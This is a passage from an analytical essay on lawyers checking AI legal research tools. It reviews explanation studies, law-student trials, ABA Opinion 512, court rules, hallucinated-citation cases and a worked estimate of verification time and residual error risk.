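The LSAT questions test reasoning from a short text, so readers have everything they need to check each step. That may be why explanations helped more with these questions than with factual ones. For the bakery's memo, an explanation could help the lawyer see that the thirty days don't add up, but it would help much less with a case the memo never mentions. The participants weren't lawyers, and only 20 people took each version of the test.

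Omissions seem especially hard to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one explanation of an AI system's moral judgment about a picture and a short story. Some explanations were sound, and the researchers had added a flaw to the others. Participants said there was an error in 69.0 per cent of explanations with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations, so they noticed fewer of the omissions than the 39.4 per cent suggests. Confident wording made people less likely to spot errors.

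Some displays seem to help. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that open the steps and results behind a chatbot's claim about data. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and wrong claims as less accurate, than without an explanation. This somewhat supports showing lawyers records of events, but the experiments measured people's opinions of the claims, which can change without changing their decisions. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people using claim-by-claim evidence trusted the model less but did not rely on it significantly less.

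The benefit can also be small. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations improved appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons.

### Trials with law students

Trials of AI in legal work have mostly tested whether it helps, without varying the reasoning it displays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

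In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools with 127 upper-level law students: OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two of six tasks with each tool and two without AI. LawNext (2025) reported that both tools improved the overall quality of work on four tasks, by 8 to 15 per cent for Vincent and about 10 to 28 per cent for o1-preview.

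Most of these gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that the tools improved accuracy was mixed. Work done with o1-preview had 11 hallucinations in total, and work done with Vincent had 3. The trial shows that students can produce better work with AI, but not that they are good at finding the AI's mistakes. It also doesn't establish that Vincent's sources caused the difference in hallucinations, because the two tools differed in other ways.

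In a later trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested whether using AI weakens students' own understanding. They gave about 100 upper-level law students a series of connected tasks. Half used AI to combine several sources into an account of a legal rule, and their work was 50 to 70 per cent better than that of the other half. Both groups then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better.

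But in the last task, when everyone used AI to revise their analysis, some of the strongest drafts got worse. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, students had up to 75 minutes for the first memo but only 20 for the revision, so time pressure may have contributed. The bakery's lawyer might also be better off using the tool to learn the law on notice than accepting its last-minute changes to an analysis she has already checked. All three trials tested students, who had no real clients and faced no sanctions for mistakes.

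### What professional rules and courts require

The American Bar Association issued its first ethics opinion on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers should not rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" (LawNext, 2024). How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers don't have to become experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", according to The Bar Examiner's summary of the opinion's guidance on competence.

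The opinion also allows lawyers to check a tool's output less if they have had good experience with it. An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion warns that the tools change quickly. That objection seems right, particularly for products whose vendors can replace the underlying model, since a lawyer who checked many of the old model's reports may have learned little about the new one.

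ABA opinions guide lawyers but don't bind courts. In US federal civil cases, the person who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state recently changed its court rules so that filings must include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in England held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

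None of these rules requires a lawyer to obtain or file the tool's reasoning. Some US judges also make lawyers disclose that they used AI, but that disclosure doesn't explain how the tool reached a conclusion. Thomson Reuters' *Legal research is more than just answers* goes further than the duties above. It states that lawyers must now be able to show "how the reasoning was applied" and that courts explicitly expect this. A research log might help a lawyer document her work, but she still has to make the inquiry herself.

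Competence arguably already includes knowing that a displayed reason may not have caused the answer, since this is one of the tool's limitations. *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil* notes that under Opinion 512 lawyers can usually meet their duty of technological competence by studying the subject themselves or consulting someone who knows more. That would be enough to learn about the general problem, but to learn how serious it is in a particular product, they would need tests that vendors have not published.

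Courts reasonably focus on authorities, because a judge can look up a case but can't inspect a model's internal states. Many filings fail even this check. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-generated false material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. According to the legal technology company Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that over 800 involve licensed lawyers.

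The totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem or contained mistakes that no court noticed. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely. The database also can't measure how often a tool's stated reasons differ from the real causes of its answers, because a court has no reason to object to a real case that supports the argument, even if the model never used it.

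Checking a citation isn't always enough to fix the argument. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants complained that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases.

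Courts can also hold a lawyer responsible for work that arrived too late to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge fined two of them, but did not fine the third, the local lawyer, after he explained that he had received the brief at the last minute.

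### Whether checking costs more than the tool saves

Thomson Reuters argues that when a tool hides its reasoning, lawyers often lose the time they saved because they have to verify the answer. A displayed rationale can reduce some of this work. A link to the right paragraph of *Hale* saves a search through the whole judgment, and a written chain of steps gives the lawyer a list of points to check. But if she skips *Dunmore* because the explanation sounds convincing, she saves time by not checking the answer.

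LawNext's account of the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much time AI tools can save. Vincent reduced completion times by 14 to 37 per cent on five of the six tasks, and o1-preview by 12 to 28 per cent. These times include whatever checking the students did, but the hallucinations in their work suggest that some didn't check enough.

Suppose a memo with twelve authorities would take the bakery's lawyer five hours without AI, and the tool saves a quarter of that, or 75 minutes. Reading all twelve at ten minutes each would take two hours, but only part of that offsets the saving, because she would have read most of the important cases anyway. The extra time goes to reading authorities she wouldn't otherwise have needed and following the tool's mistakes.

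Checking only the most important authorities leaves a substantial risk of error. If the tool misdescribes 3 per cent of authorities, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among twelve authorities is about 31 per cent. If a lawyer reads four and corrects any mistakes in them, the chance of at least one among the other eight is about 22 per cent. Those eight may matter less to the conclusion, but she is still responsible for them if they appear in a court filing. She might accept that risk for an informal note to a colleague.

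She should also set aside time to search for authorities that aren't in the memo. In the earlier example, a memo from the tool that leaned towards its user's client left a 20 per cent chance that a contrary decision was missing. If her own search would find such a decision 80 per cent of the time, even when the tool had left it out, a search that finds nothing reduces that chance to about 5 per cent. That is close to the risk with an even-handed tool, and she doesn't need to know why her tool might have omitted the decision.
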